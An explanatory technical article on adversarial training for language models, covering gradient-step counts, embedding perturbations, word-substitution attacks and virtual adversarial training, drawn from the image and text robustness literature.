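# Why adversarial training for language models usually uses one or a few gradient steps

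## Adversarial training, gradient steps and word embeddings

Adversarial training fits a machine learning model to inputs altered to increase its error. The method developed in image classification, where researchers typically take about seven to forty small steps to find a faint change to the pixels that raises the error. Each step follows the gradient, the direction in which the error rises fastest. Work on language models mostly uses one to three steps.

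Words can't be changed by tiny amounts, so researchers alter their embeddings, the vectors of real numbers that a model uses to represent them. A slightly shifted vector generally corresponds to no word, so nobody can type it. *Adversarial Training Methods for Semi-Supervised Text Classification* (Miyato, Dai and Goodfellow, 2016), which brought the method to text, therefore proposed it only as a way to improve accuracy on ordinary text, not as a defence against attackers. With that aim there is less reason to find the worst possible change, and each extra gradient step requires another pass through the whole network. This argument for using few steps is much weaker when the aim is to resist an attack.

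### The training objective

An adversarial example is an input altered so that a model gets it wrong, even though the right answer has not changed. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013) treated finding one as an optimisation problem, where the goal is the smallest change to an image's pixels that makes a classifier output a given wrong label. Such a change can be tiny, as when Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, made the image classifier GoogLeNet label a panda as a gibbon by changing each pixel by about the smallest difference that an 8-bit image can record.

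To train on such examples is to solve one problem nested inside another. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote it in the form that most later work uses:

min over θ of E [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(f(x + δ), y) ]

The input is x, the right answer is y, and f is the model, with parameters θ. The loss L grows as the model gives less probability to the right answer, and E is the average over the data. The perturbation δ is the vector that the attacker adds to the input. Its size, measured by a norm, is at most the radius ε. Under the L∞ norm, the size of δ is the largest change to any single pixel, and under the L2 norm, it is the ordinary length of the vector. The norm ball is the set of all points within distance ε of the original input.

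The inner maximisation holds the parameters fixed and searches the ball for the perturbation that raises the loss most. The outer minimisation then updates the parameters to lower the loss under that perturbation. Training alternates between the two on each batch, so the perturbations are always chosen for the current model.

If the inner maximum is small for some input, no perturbation in the ball can fool the model there, whatever method produced it. This guarantee depends on the true maximum, which a search only approximates. The number of steps matters because a weak search can stop at a point of moderate loss and miss a worse one elsewhere in the ball. The model may then learn to withstand little beyond that weak search.

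### One step or many

The optimiser that the 2013 work used was too slow to run inside a training loop. Goodfellow and colleagues replaced it with a single gradient computation. They treated the loss as if it were a straight slope near x, in which case the best perturbation under the L∞ norm is

δ = ε · sign(∇L)

where ∇L is the gradient of the loss with respect to the input. Every pixel moves by the full ε, up or down, whichever raises the loss. This is the fast gradient sign method. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, it made one network misclassify 89.4% of the altered images. Goodfellow and colleagues then trained the same kind of network on an equal mix of the ordinary loss and the loss at the perturbed images, and its error on altered digits fell to 17.9%. Its error on unaltered digits fell as well, from 0.94% to 0.84%. So one of the earliest practical uses of adversarial training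 gave a small gain on ordinary data, with one step.

Projected gradient descent (PGD) repeats the move. For a ball under the L2 norm, the usual choice for embeddings, the update is

δₜ₊₁ = Π( δₜ + α · g(δₜ) / ‖g(δₜ)‖ )

Here g(δₜ) is the gradient of the loss at the current perturbation, and dividing it by its norm leaves only its direction. Each step moves the perturbation a distance α, the step size, in that direction. The operator Π leaves the new point unchanged if it lies inside the ball and otherwise moves it to the nearest point on the surface. The search stops after K steps. Mądry and colleagues worked with L∞ balls, so they used the sign of the gradient instead of the normalized gradient, and they started from a random point in the ball.

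In a small example, the perturbation has two numbers and starts at zero, with ε = 1 and α = 0.6. If the first gradient points along (3, 4), the first step leads to (0.36, 0.48). If the second gradient points along (4, 3), the second step leads to (0.84, 0.84), whose length is about 1.19, and the projection shortens it to (0.71, 0.71). A single step of length 1 from zero would have led to (0.6, 0.8). The two results differ only because the gradient changed direction between steps. If it had kept pointing along (3, 4), the two steps would also have ended at (0.6, 0.8) after projection.

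On images, the gradient does change direction within the perturbation radius, at least at the radii Mądry and colleagues studied. When they trained networks on one-step examples with a large ε, the networks fitted the narrow range of perturbations that one step produces. These networks did poorly on natural images and had no robustness against projected gradient descent (PGD), a multi-step attack. Multi-step search worked much better. When Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around single test images, the loss always levelled off at nearly the same value, even though the end points were far apart. They could not rule out an isolated higher maximum, but they did not find one with first-order methods, which use only gradients.

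They also reported that at smaller radii the loss was often close enough to linear that one step landed near the points PGD found, and one-step examples were then reasonable to train on. This exception matters more for language than it did for their own work.

Mądry and colleagues used 40 steps for MNIST. For CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, they used 7 steps of size 2 with a radius of 8, on a pixel scale of 0 to 255. The resulting CIFAR-10 network classified 56.1% of test images correctly under a one-step attack, 50.0% under 7 steps of PGD and 45.8% under 20. Testing with only one step would have overstated the network's accuracy under the 20-step attack by about ten percentage points.

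Adversarial training with many gradient steps takes a lot of computation on ImageNet, which has over a million training photographs in a thousand classes. In *Feature Denoising for Improving Adversarial Robustness*, Xie, Wu and colleagues (2018) ran 30 PGD steps before each parameter update, which multiplied the computation by about 30. Their larger baseline network took about 52 hours to train on 128 graphics processors. *Adversarial Training*, a survey by Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), distinguishes conventional training, which uses multi-step attacks, from "fast" training, which uses single-step attacks. *Generalist++* (2025) describes ImageNet experiments that cut the search from 10 steps to 3. Using three steps is therefore not unique to language models, although in image research it is a compromise made to save computation.

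### How text enters a model

A language model takes numbers as input, so software first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up each token's number in a fixed vocabulary. The textbook chapter *Transformers* gives the example "thanks for all the", which might become 5, 4000, 10532, 2224. Each number corresponds to a one-hot vector, a list as long as the vocabulary with a 1 at the token's position and 0 everywhere else. Multiplying the one-hot vector by the embedding matrix, which stores one learned vector per token, picks out that token's vector, called its embedding.

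The model then adds information about position, since the embedding of "thanks" is the same wherever the word appears. BERT, a widely used language model with a 30,000-token vocabulary, sums three vectors to form the input at each position: one for the token, one for the position, and one for the segment of the input that contains the token (*BERT*, 2018). The sums pass through a stack of layers called transformer blocks, and an output layer turns the result into probabilities.

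A language model's input is discrete until the embedding lookup. Each entry of a one-hot vector is 0 or 1, and a vector with 0.98 in one place and 0.02 in another does not correspond to any token. Embeddings consist of real numbers, as pixels do for practical purposes, and the backward pass already used in training can give the gradient of the loss with respect to them. Researchers can therefore apply the adversarial training methods used for images by perturbing embeddings instead of tokens. *FreeLB* (Zhu, Cheng and colleagues, 2019) writes the embeddings of a text as X = VZ, where Z holds the one-hot vectors and V is the embedding matrix, and then maximises L(f(X + δ), y) over perturbations δ of bounded size. It perturbs only the token embeddings, not the position or segment vectors.

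Most of these models go through two stages of training. In pre-training, the model learns from a large amount of unlabelled text. Fine-tuning then adjusts the pre-trained parameters using labelled examples of one task, such as deciding whether a film review is favourable. Zhu and colleagues add their perturbations only during fine-tuning, which requires less computation. Even so, they estimate that ordinary multi-step PGD increases running time by an order of magnitude, which they call catastrophic for large models.

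### Robustness and clean accuracy

Research on adversarial training uses two measures of success. Clean accuracy is accuracy on unaltered test data. Robustness is, in practice, accuracy on test data after an attacker has made the most damaging changes possible within a set of allowed changes. For images, adversarial training mostly did not improve clean accuracy, even though a model that withstands the worst case might be expected to do better on ordinary data too.

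Mądry and colleagues' wide CIFAR-10 network reached 95.2% clean accuracy with ordinary training and 87.3% with adversarial training. On ImageNet, Xie and colleagues' baseline fell from 78.91% to 62.32%. Zhu and colleagues cite these two works for drops of "as much as 10%" on CIFAR-10 and 15% on ImageNet, and contrast them with the gains that others had seen in language models. The actual drops were about 8 and 17 points, but this difference doesn't affect the contrast.

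In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) constructed a simple classification problem in which high accuracy on clean inputs conflicts with accuracy under attack. Each input has one strong feature that matches the correct label 95% of the time and many weak features that are each only slightly informative. The average of the weak features predicts the label almost perfectly, so ordinary training relies on them. But an attacker who can shift every feature by a small amount can make the weak features indicate the wrong label. Tsipras and colleagues proved that any classifier with at least 99% clean accuracy on this problem has at most 19% accuracy under attack. A classifier that uses only the strong feature gets 95% on both. More data would not help, because the conflict comes from the data distribution itself.

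It is unclear whether photographs resemble this case. In *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy*, Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues (2020) showed for linear regression that clean error can rise even when a perfectly accurate and robust predictor exists. On CIFAR-10, they found that robust self-training, which adds unlabelled data, reduced both clean error and error under attack. This suggests that at least part of the loss comes from the training method and the amount of data.

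The losses in clean accuracy are smaller now but persist. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) compared 186 robust image models with ordinary models of the same or a similar architecture. The robust models' clean accuracy was lower by an average of 7.6 points on CIFAR-10 under the L∞ norm and 8.5 points on ImageNet. The most robust CIFAR-10 model in the collection has 93.6% clean accuracy and 75.28% under AutoAttack, a standard battery of four attacks; the most robust ImageNet model has 78.80% and 62.12%. The ImageNet average is not directly comparable with the 17-point drop in Xie and colleagues' work, because they trained with a radius about four times as large. The newest models in the collection date from 2024.

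*Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) lists a 2024 ImageNet model with 79.1% clean accuracy, 55.6% under 100 steps of PGD and 53.1% under AutoAttack, so even 100 steps of PGD missed some weaknesses. In *Robust Alignment*, Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026) still treat the trade-off between clean accuracy and robustness as an obstacle to using adversarial training in practice. They report that the trade-off is commonly explained by adversarial training forcing the model to draw a more complicated boundary between classes. They found that using weaker perturbations for the training images nearest that boundary left robustness almost unchanged, and that a suitable choice of strength improved clean accuracy. A method based partly on this finding improved the trade-off on three image data sets.

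A result from image research may help explain why the results for language differed. Tsipras and colleagues varied the number of training images and found that adversarial training raised clean accuracy when there were few, most clearly on MNIST. The benefit shrank as they added data and eventually turned into a loss. Fine-tuning datasets are often at the small end of that range. Two of the tasks on which Zhu and colleagues tested their method have about 3,700 and 8,500 training examples. Extending the result to language is only a conjecture, since Tsipras and colleagues worked with images and a pre-trained model has already seen far more text than its labelled examples.

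## Why a small change to a vector is not a change to a text

Researchers measure the size of a change to a text by the distance between the vectors that represent its tokens. That distance is a poor guide to how large the change seems to a reader.

### One-hot vectors

In a vocabulary of 30,000 tokens, the one-hot vectors for "good" and "great" differ in two entries, by 1 in each, so their L2 distance is √(1² + 1²) = √2, or about 1.41. Any two different tokens are the same distance apart, so "good" is as far from "great" as it is from "bad" or "Tuesday".

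Apart from the original text, a norm ball with a radius below √2 therefore contains only mixtures that no text produces. At a radius of √2, it includes every text that differs from the original in one token, which for a 20-token sentence means 20 × 29,999, or about 600,000 texts. Most of them are nonsense, and some mean the opposite of the original. No radius includes "great" but excludes "bad". Texts with k replacements are included once the radius reaches √(2k).

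### Distances between embeddings

A model learns its embeddings, so some tokens end up closer together than others, but they are still isolated points. The language model GPT-J has 50,257 of them in a space of 4,096 dimensions. According to the blog post *Mapping the semantic void II*, 95% lie within 0.1 of the surface of a sphere of radius 1 around their mean. The rest of the space contains almost no tokens. A model can still process a vector from the empty part because it only multiplies and adds numbers, and the post describes the definitions GPT-J generates for points between two tokens. But no typed text produces such a vector, and a gradient step has practically no chance of landing exactly on another token.

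An attacker could try rounding the perturbed vector to the nearest token. If the perturbation is small, rounding undoes it, because a vector that has moved less than half the distance to the nearest other token is still closest to its original one. If the perturbation is large, rounding produces incoherent text. *SemRoDe* (Formento, Feng and colleagues, 2024) perturbed a news item about the golfer Tiger Woods with about 30 steps of size 5, using FreeLB++, a version of Zhu and colleagues' method with a larger radius. After rounding, "already lost out on the majors" had become "strong lost partners love the majors".

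Attacks that start from an optimised vector have the same problem. *One Token Embedding Is Enough to Deadlock Your Large Reasoning Model* (2025) reports that rounding such a vector to real tokens often moves it too far for the attack to work. Another option is to train a second network to turn vectors back into sentences, but this adds errors of its own. In one example from *On Adversarial Examples for Text Classification by Perturbing Latent Representations* (Sooksatra, Khanal and Rivas, 2024), a report on American cyclists' Olympic medals came back as a report on Indian cricket, even though its vector had not been perturbed.

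Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, measured the distance from each of the 30,522 tokens in BERT-tiny, a very small version of BERT, to its nearest neighbour. Under the L∞ norm, the median distance was 0.106, and the closest pair lay 0.030 apart. They wanted to prove properties of the model for every point in a small ball. The radii they used for BERT-tiny, 0.001 to 0.002, are at most 7% of the distance between the closest pair, so a ball of that size contains only one text.

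Training radii are larger, and most researchers measure them in the L2 norm. For vectors with D coordinates, the L2 distance is at least the L∞ distance and at most √D times it. BERT-tiny has 128 coordinates per token, so the median nearest neighbour is between 0.106 and 1.2 away in L2 distance. If the difference is spread over the coordinates roughly like random noise, the distance is about 0.4.

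Formento and colleagues give 0.5 as the normal size of a perturbation in adversarial training. By a rough estimate for BERT-tiny, a perturbation of that size could just reach a typical token's nearest neighbour if all of it were applied to that token's position. BERT-tiny is much smaller than the models people usually train this way.

In Miyato and colleagues' experiments, the perturbations were much too small to turn one word's vector into another's. The researchers rescaled the embeddings so that each coordinate had a variance of 1, which gives a typical vector of 256 coordinates a length of about √256 = 16. A perturbation radius of 5 worked very well on film reviews, but it applied to the whole review, which averaged 239 words. Spread evenly, a perturbation of length 5 moves each word's vector by 5/√239, or about 0.32, which is 2% of a typical vector's length.

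### Several replacements at once

The embeddings of a text form one long vector, so the squares of the separate distances add up. If an attacker replaces k tokens and each replacement lies at distance d from the original, the whole text moves by

√(d² + d² + … + d²) = d√k

Four token replacements move the text twice as far as one. *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) uses the same square root of summed squares to estimate how much a set of replacements can disturb a model. In the BERT-tiny estimate, one replacement moves the text by 0.4, which is within a radius of 0.5, but two such replacements move it by 0.57, which is outside that radius.

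This arithmetic applies when one radius covers the whole text, as it does in Miyato and colleagues' and Zhu and colleagues' methods. *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks* (2024) instead gives each token its own ball, so any number of tokens can be replaced as long as each replacement lies within its token's ball. A radius of 0.5 per token therefore allows much more movement than a radius of 0.5 per text. With 20 tokens, the whole text can move by up to 0.5 × √20, or about 2.2.

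In another respect, a ball allows more than a word substitution does, because a perturbation can shift every position at once instead of only the position of the swapped word. *Bounded Reachability & Jailbreak Detection via Contraction-Constrained State Space Models* (2026) gives this as one reason to treat its comparison between radii and text edits only as a guide to orders of magnitude. The comparison measured L∞ distances for typing errors, synonyms and antonyms. The paper's experiments with a small classifier used a radius of 0.0001, well below the average distance between a word and the same word with a letter missing.

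### Neighbours with opposite meanings

Even when another token lies close by, it may not mean the same thing. Some of the closest pairs do differ only trivially. Chen and colleagues note that in models such as Qwen2.5-7B, "hi" with and without a leading space are separate tokens that often lie close together, as do various punctuation marks. Swapping these hardly affects the output, but only a small fraction of possible swaps are this harmless.

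Other close pairs are opposites. A language model learns its embeddings from the contexts in which words appear, and "good" and "bad" can describe the same nouns. Miyato and colleagues listed the nearest neighbours of "good" in their baseline model, which they had pre-trained as a language model and then trained on film reviews without perturbations. The first four were "great", "decent", "bad" and "excellent", in that order. The cosine distance between "good" and "bad", which is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between their vectors, was 0.361.

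Adversarial training moved "bad" from 3rd to 19th among the nearest neighbours of "good", at a distance of 0.463, and moved "good" from 4th to 36th among the neighbours of "bad". Random noise moved "bad" only from 3rd to 6th among the neighbours of "good". Adversarial training also brought the 15 nearest neighbours of "great" closer to it than in the baseline. Miyato and colleagues attribute the separation of "good" and "bad" to the training objective, which requires that no small change can reverse the meaning of a review.

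The perturbations probably never reached from one word to the other. If both vectors have the typical length of 16, a cosine distance of 0.361 corresponds to an L2 distance of about 13.6, far more than the radius of 5. Adversarial training seems to have pushed the two words apart merely by making the model's answer stable over part of the distance between them. This is useful for classifying ordinary reviews, but it doesn't show that the model can withstand an attacker who replaces words.

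### How word-substitution attacks work

Two widely used attacks, TextFooler (2019) and BERT-Attack (2020), change the text itself. Neither needs the model's gradients or embeddings, only its confidence in each answer when it is given a text.

The attacker starts by listing candidate replacements for each word. TextFooler takes them from a set of word vectors separate from the model under attack. The survey *Token-Modification Adversarial Attacks for Natural Language Processing* (2021) points out that ordinary word vectors would supply antonyms along with synonyms. TextFooler therefore uses counter-fitted vectors, which are adjusted so that only synonyms stay close together. *Adversarial Training with Fast Gradient Projection Method* (2020) also uses counter-fitted vectors, and treats words within an L2 distance of 0.5 of each other as synonyms.

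Other researchers set a minimum cosine instead. *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (2020) shows that the two rules are equivalent for vectors of length 1, where a minimum cosine of c is the same as a maximum distance of √(2 − 2c). A maximum distance of 0.5 then corresponds to a minimum cosine of 0.875. This distance cannot be compared with a training radius of 0.5, because the two are measured in different spaces.

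BERT-Attack gets its candidates from a BERT model that predicts which words fit the position, given the rest of the sentence. Words that fit the same position can differ widely in meaning. BERT's candidates also rarely match those from counter-fitted vectors, so a defender has no agreed list of synonyms to train on. For each word, Formento and colleagues divided the number of candidates that both sources offered by the number that at least one offered, and the average was 3.6%.

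The attacker must then find a combination of replacements that makes the model err. If each of m words has n candidates, the attacker can leave each word alone or choose any of its candidates, which gives (n + 1)^m possible texts. With 50 candidates for each of 20 words, that is 51^20, or about 10^34. Even if the attacker may change at most six of the 20 words (30%), about 600 trillion texts remain.

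There are too many combinations of word replacements to try them all, so these attacks use a greedy search. The search goes through the words one at a time, starting with those that most affect the model's answer. For each word, it keeps the replacement that most lowers the model's confidence in the right answer, and it stops when the model gets the text wrong. With 20 words and 50 candidate replacements for each, this takes about a thousand queries. Because the search skips most combinations, it may fail even when an untried combination would make the model get the text wrong.

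Finally, the attacker checks that the altered text still resembles the original. A common method uses the Universal Sentence Encoder, which represents a whole sentence as one vector, and rejects the altered text if the angle between the two sentence vectors is too large. Formento and colleagues allow an angle of 0.5 radians (about 29 degrees), which they convert to a similarity score of 1 − 0.5/π = 0.84. They also write this limit as ε, although it restricts the angle between sentence vectors, not the distance between embeddings.

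### Whether the right answer survives

An altered input is an adversarial example only if the right answer stays the same. Researchers can usually assume this for photographs when the change is too faint to see, but replacing one word in a text can change the right answer.

*InfoBERT* (2020) defines an adversarial text as one in which each replaced word lies within ε of the original in embedding space, the model's answer changes from right to wrong, and an ideal judge, such as a human reader, would give both texts the same label. A program can check the distances and the model's answers, but not whether an ideal judge would give both texts the same label. Zhu and colleagues cite this difficulty as a reason for not producing real adversarial texts. The meaning of a word depends on its context, so without human evaluation it is unclear how to replace words and be sure of keeping the label.

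An automatic check can also let through a replacement that makes no sense. In the Tiger Woods item, TextFooler changed "lost out on the majors" to "lost out on the commandant", as if "majors" meant army officers rather than golf tournaments. Formento and colleagues mark this as a good replacement, and in a sense it is, because their task was to sort news by topic and the item is still recognisably about sport. Whether a label survives a replacement depends on the task. For example, changing "good" to "bad" in a film review reverses its verdict but doesn't change its topic.

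Word-substitution attacks may usually damage a text's meaning. Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021), in *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification*, examined four such attack methods on BERT and concluded that between 96% and 99% of the attacks they analysed did not preserve meaning. They argue that the attacks succeed mainly because they feed the model poor data. The figure combines human ratings of single substitutions with a probability calculation, rather than using ratings of whole altered texts. A text can also lose some of its meaning and keep its label. Still, the finding suggests that accuracy under attack, as usually measured, makes models look more fragile than they are.

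Perturbing embeddings doesn't remove the difficulty. Zhu and colleagues keep the perturbation small and assume that the right answer stays the same, but nobody can check this by reading because the perturbed embeddings don't correspond to actual text. Barham and Feizi (2019), in *Interpretable Adversarial Training for Text*, warn that the usual method perturbs every word, which may raise the chance of reversing the true label. Their method perturbs only a few words, moving each toward a real neighbouring word, partly so that people can see what the perturbation is doing.

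### Is an attack on embeddings "strictly stronger"?

Zhu and colleagues call their embedding-based adversary "strictly stronger than a more conventional text-based adversary" because it can change embeddings in ways that no text can. If this were right, a model that withstood every perturbation in the ball would also withstand word substitutions, so embedding-space training would defend against them.

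The reason they give supports only half of the claim. It shows that the embedding adversary has options that the text adversary lacks, but to be strictly stronger, it would also need every option that the text adversary has. Without a limit on the size of the perturbation, it would have them, at least for replacements that keep the number of tokens the same, because it could move each embedding all the way to the embedding of the new word. But adversarial training always sets a limit. With a single radius ε for the whole text, the embedding adversary can reproduce k replacements, each at distance d, only if d√k ≤ ε. If the text adversary can make replacements that exceed this limit, neither adversary is strictly stronger than the other.

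Formento and colleagues argue that real substitutions often fall outside the ball. Attackers limit their substitutions by similarity of meaning, not by L2 distance, and the distance varies from one pair of words to the next, so it is hard for a defender to set a suitable radius in advance. The BERT-tiny estimate supports this. A single swap with the nearest neighbour just fits within a radius of 0.5, but replacing six words of twenty moves the text by at least about 0.4 × √6, or 1.0. The distance would often be larger, since a good synonym need not be the nearest token.

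Some attacks have no counterpart in the ball. A misspelling or unusual capital letters can split a word into different tokens, and an added word shifts every token after it. For this reason, Chen and colleagues leave attacks that greatly change the number of tokens out of their estimate.

Even for replacements inside the ball, the claim is about the worst perturbation there, and a search with one or a few gradient steps may not find it.

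A larger radius would cover more substitutions, but it would also include more words that change the right answer. In Miyato and colleagues' baseline, "bad" is closer to "good" than "excellent" is, measured by cosine distance. A radius around "good" large enough to include "excellent" would therefore also include "bad", and the model would learn to call a favourable review favourable even after "bad" replaced "good".

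## How a perturbation of embeddings is computed

Miyato and colleagues used the simplest version of the method, which takes one gradient step. Most later methods change only one or two parts of it.

### One training update

For a labelled text, the update runs in this order:

1. Look up the embedding of each token. Together the embeddings form X.
2. Run the model on X and compute the loss L.
3. Run the backward pass to get g, the gradient of L with respect to X. Like X, it has one vector per token.
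4. Set δ = ε · g / ‖g‖.
5. Run the model again, this time on X + δ, and compute the loss there.
6. Change the weights to lower the sum of the two losses, treating δ as a constant.

The formula in step 4 comes from treating the loss as linear near X. A small perturbation δ then changes the loss by about g · δ, the sum of the products of their matching coordinates. Among all vectors of length ε, the one pointing along g makes this sum largest, raising the predicted loss by ε‖g‖. Each coordinate moves in proportion to its gradient, unlike in the fast gradient sign method.

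Treating δ as a constant in step 6 is a shortcut. The perturbation depends on the weights, because the gradient does, and an exact derivative would have to account for that dependence using second derivatives. If δ truly maximized the loss, the shortcut would still give the exact derivative, since a slight shift in the worst perturbation doesn't change the loss there to first order. After a single step δ only estimates the maximum, so the shortcut is an approximation, though it may be a helpful one. Miyato, Maeda and colleagues (2017), in *Virtual Adversarial Training*, ignore the same dependence in a related method because accounting for it takes a lot of computation and makes the weight updates noisier, which hurts performance.

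Dropout sets randomly chosen numbers in the network to zero during training, so the gradient may be computed on a different version of the network from the one used in the second pass. Zhu and colleagues therefore zero the same numbers throughout an update. On CoLA, a task of judging whether sentences are grammatical, this raised their score from 69.3 to 71.1.

Zhu and colleagues add the perturbation δ only to the token embeddings. BERT sums the token, position and segment embeddings, so adding δ to either of the other two instead would produce the same input. The choice matters when a method stores a perturbation and reuses it wherever the same token appears.

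### One norm for the text or one for each token

Suppose a text has two tokens, each with an embedding of two numbers. The gradient is (0.6, 0) for the first token and (0, 0.8) for the second, and ε = 0.5. The gradient for the whole text has length √(0.36 + 0.64) = 1, so step 4 halves the gradient. If the norm is computed separately for each token, the formula divides each token's gradient by the length of that gradient.

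| | First token | Second token | Length of δ | Predicted rise in loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One norm for the text | (0.3, 0) | (0, 0.4) | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| One norm for each token | (0.5, 0) | (0, 0.5) | 0.71 | 0.7 |

The second row has a larger predicted rise only because its perturbation is longer. Per unit of length, the text-level norm produces a slightly larger predicted rise because it gives the best direction for the text as a whole.

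The difference grows when the gradients are less equal in size. If the first token's gradient were (0.06, 0), normalizing over the whole text would move that token by only 0.04 and the second by almost 0.5. Normalizing each token separately would still move both by 0.5, although the first hardly affects the answer.

### Stopping the embeddings from growing

If the radius of the perturbation is fixed, training can lower the loss under perturbation by enlarging the embeddings, without the model learning anything useful. For example, if training multiplies every embedding by ten and divides the weights of the first layer by ten, the model's answers on ordinary text stay the same, but a perturbation of length 0.5 has a tenth of its former effect.

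Miyato and colleagues close the loophole by normalising the embeddings before they add the perturbation:

v̄ₖ = (vₖ − E(v)) / √Var(v)

Here vₖ is the learned vector of word k. E(v) and Var(v) are the mean and variance of each coordinate over the vocabulary, weighted by each word's frequency in the training texts. Multiplying every vector by ten multiplies the top and bottom of the fraction by ten, so v̄ₖ doesn't change.

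This fixes the average scale of the word vectors but not the scale of each one. Rare words contribute little to the variance, so their vectors can still grow large. For a word that accounts for one in 10,000 words in the text, a coordinate could in principle reach √10,000 = 100, compared with a typical size of 1.

Normalising the embeddings did not by itself improve accuracy. Without any perturbation, Miyato and colleagues' model had an error rate of 7.39% on film reviews with normalised embeddings and 7.33% with unnormalised ones.

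Zhu and colleagues don't rescale the embeddings, so training could weaken the perturbation δ by making the embeddings larger. Omitting this step is easier to defend in fine-tuning, which starts from pre-trained embeddings and usually makes only a few passes over the data, so the vectors have little time to grow. Rescaling them would also give the pre-trained layers inputs unlike those they were trained on. BERT has a normalisation layer, but it doesn't prevent the weakening because it comes after the perturbation. If the embeddings grow tenfold, that layer shrinks δ along with them.

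Without normalisation, the radius depends on the scale of the model's embeddings. Zhu and colleagues chose radii from 0.15 to 0.6 for eight tasks in GLUE, a standard collection of language-understanding tests. These aren't directly comparable with the radius of 5 that worked for Miyato and colleagues' normalised embeddings. The later language model DeBERTa still perturbs normalised embeddings, as *Improved Text Classification via Contrastive Adversarial Training* (Pan, Hang and colleagues, 2021) notes.

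### Virtual adversarial training

The update described so far needs the right answer in order to compute the loss. Virtual adversarial training uses the model's own current answer in its place, so it also works on unlabelled text. It measures how far a perturbation changes the model's probabilities by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

D(δ) = Σ p(y | X) · log [ p(y | X) / p(y | X + δ) ]

The sum runs over the possible answers y. D is zero if the perturbation leaves the probabilities unchanged and positive otherwise. The training algorithm searches the norm ball for the δ that makes D largest, then changes the weights to reduce D at that δ.

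The one-step formula fails here because the gradient of D at δ = 0 is zero, so step 4 would divide zero by zero. The gradient is zero because D is never negative and equals zero at δ = 0, which makes that point a minimum. Direct calculation gives the same result. The gradient there is −Σ ∇p(y | X), which is zero because the probabilities always sum to 1.

The first term that doesn't vanish is the second-order one:

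D(δ) ≈ ½ δᵀHδ

H is the matrix of second derivatives of D at δ = 0. Its eigenvectors are the directions that H stretches without turning, and each eigenvalue is the amount of stretching. The perturbation to find is εu, where u is the unit eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue, λ₁. Among perturbations of length ε, it gives the largest D, which is about ½ε²λ₁.

H is too large to compute directly. A 239-word film review with 256 numbers per word has 61,184 coordinates, so H has about 3.7 billion entries. Miyato, Maeda and colleagues therefore use power iteration. They start from a random vector d of length 1 and replace it with Hd/‖Hd‖. Multiplying by H stretches the part of d along each eigenvector by the matching eigenvalue, so the part along u comes to dominate.

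If H has eigenvalues 10 and 1 along the two axes and d = (0.6, 0.8), then Hd = (6, 0.8), which becomes (0.99, 0.13) after scaling to length 1. Replacing d with this vector raises dᵀHd from 4.2 to 9.8, where the maximum for a vector of length 1 is 10.

Nor does Hd require the matrix. It is the rate at which the gradient of D changes as one moves from zero along d. Since the gradient at zero is itself zero,

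Hd ≈ ∇D(ξd) / ξ

for a small number ξ, which Miyato, Maeda and colleagues set to one millionth. One power iteration therefore takes a single gradient computation, made a tiny random distance away from X. With g = ∇D(ξd), the perturbation is again δ = ε · g / ‖g‖.

They were surprised that one iteration was enough for high performance on their image benchmarks. Further iterations brought no substantial improvement on handwritten digits. The small number of classes is probably part of the reason. With C classes, the probabilities can vary in only C − 1 independent ways, so H has at most C − 1 nonzero eigenvalues. Film reviews have two classes, favourable and unfavourable, so H has only one. A single iteration then finds the right line from almost any starting vector.

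In the two-class case, that line is also the line of the ordinary, label-based gradient, because one probability falls by exactly as much as the other rises. To this order of approximation, the virtual perturbation equals the ordinary one except for its sign, which depends on the random d. About half the time, it makes the model more confident in its answer. For a two-class model with labelled data, the virtual method therefore doesn't find a more damaging direction than the ordinary one, but it can also learn from unlabelled reviews.

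The one iteration is still worth the extra computation compared with using d directly as noise. A random direction in 61,184 dimensions is nearly orthogonal to u, and in the two-class case its average effect on D is 1/61,184 of the maximum. In Miyato, Maeda and colleagues' experiments on CIFAR-10, random perturbations lowered the error rate from 6.67% to 6.30%, and virtual adversarial training lowered it to 5.81%.

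An update with K power iterations needs K + 2 backward passes (three when K = 1): one for the loss on labelled data, K to find the perturbation, and one to reduce D.

### Restricting the directions to real words

An unrestricted perturbation is hard to interpret. When Sato, Suzuki and colleagues (2018), in *Interpretable Adversarial Perturbation in Input Embedding Space for Text*, looked for the word toward which such a perturbation pointed most nearly, they got replacements such as "Analyze" for the marker at the end of a text. They therefore built perturbations only from directions toward existing words. For each token, they took the unit vectors d₁ to d₁₀ that point from its embedding to its ten nearest neighbours, and set

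δ = α₁d₁ + α₂d₂ + … + α₁₀d₁₀

The gradient of the loss with respect to αₖ is g · dₖ, the rate at which the loss rises as the token moves toward neighbour k. One gradient step sets each weight in proportion to its rate, with all the weights in the text normalized together.

The restriction mostly didn't reduce accuracy, though Sato and colleagues had expected it to. On film reviews, the error rate was 6.12% without the restriction and 6.08% with it, a difference of 10 reviews in 25,000. On shorter snippets of reviews, the restriction lowered the error rate from 15.84% to 14.24%, or about 17 snippets in 1,066. On DBpedia, where the task is to categorize Wikipedia pages, it raised the error rate from 0.92% to 0.99%.

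The restricted perturbations were also easier to read. In one favourable review, the strongest direction led from "better" to "worse".

Barham and Feizi object that the weights can be negative, so a token can move away from its neighbours, and that a mixture of directions doesn't correspond to replacing the token with a single other token. They keep only the neighbour direction that best matches each token's perturbation and leave 75% of the words in a text unperturbed. Their method's accuracy on film reviews was 93.54%, compared with 93.58% for both the unrestricted method and Sato and colleagues' version, and 92.69% without adversarial training.

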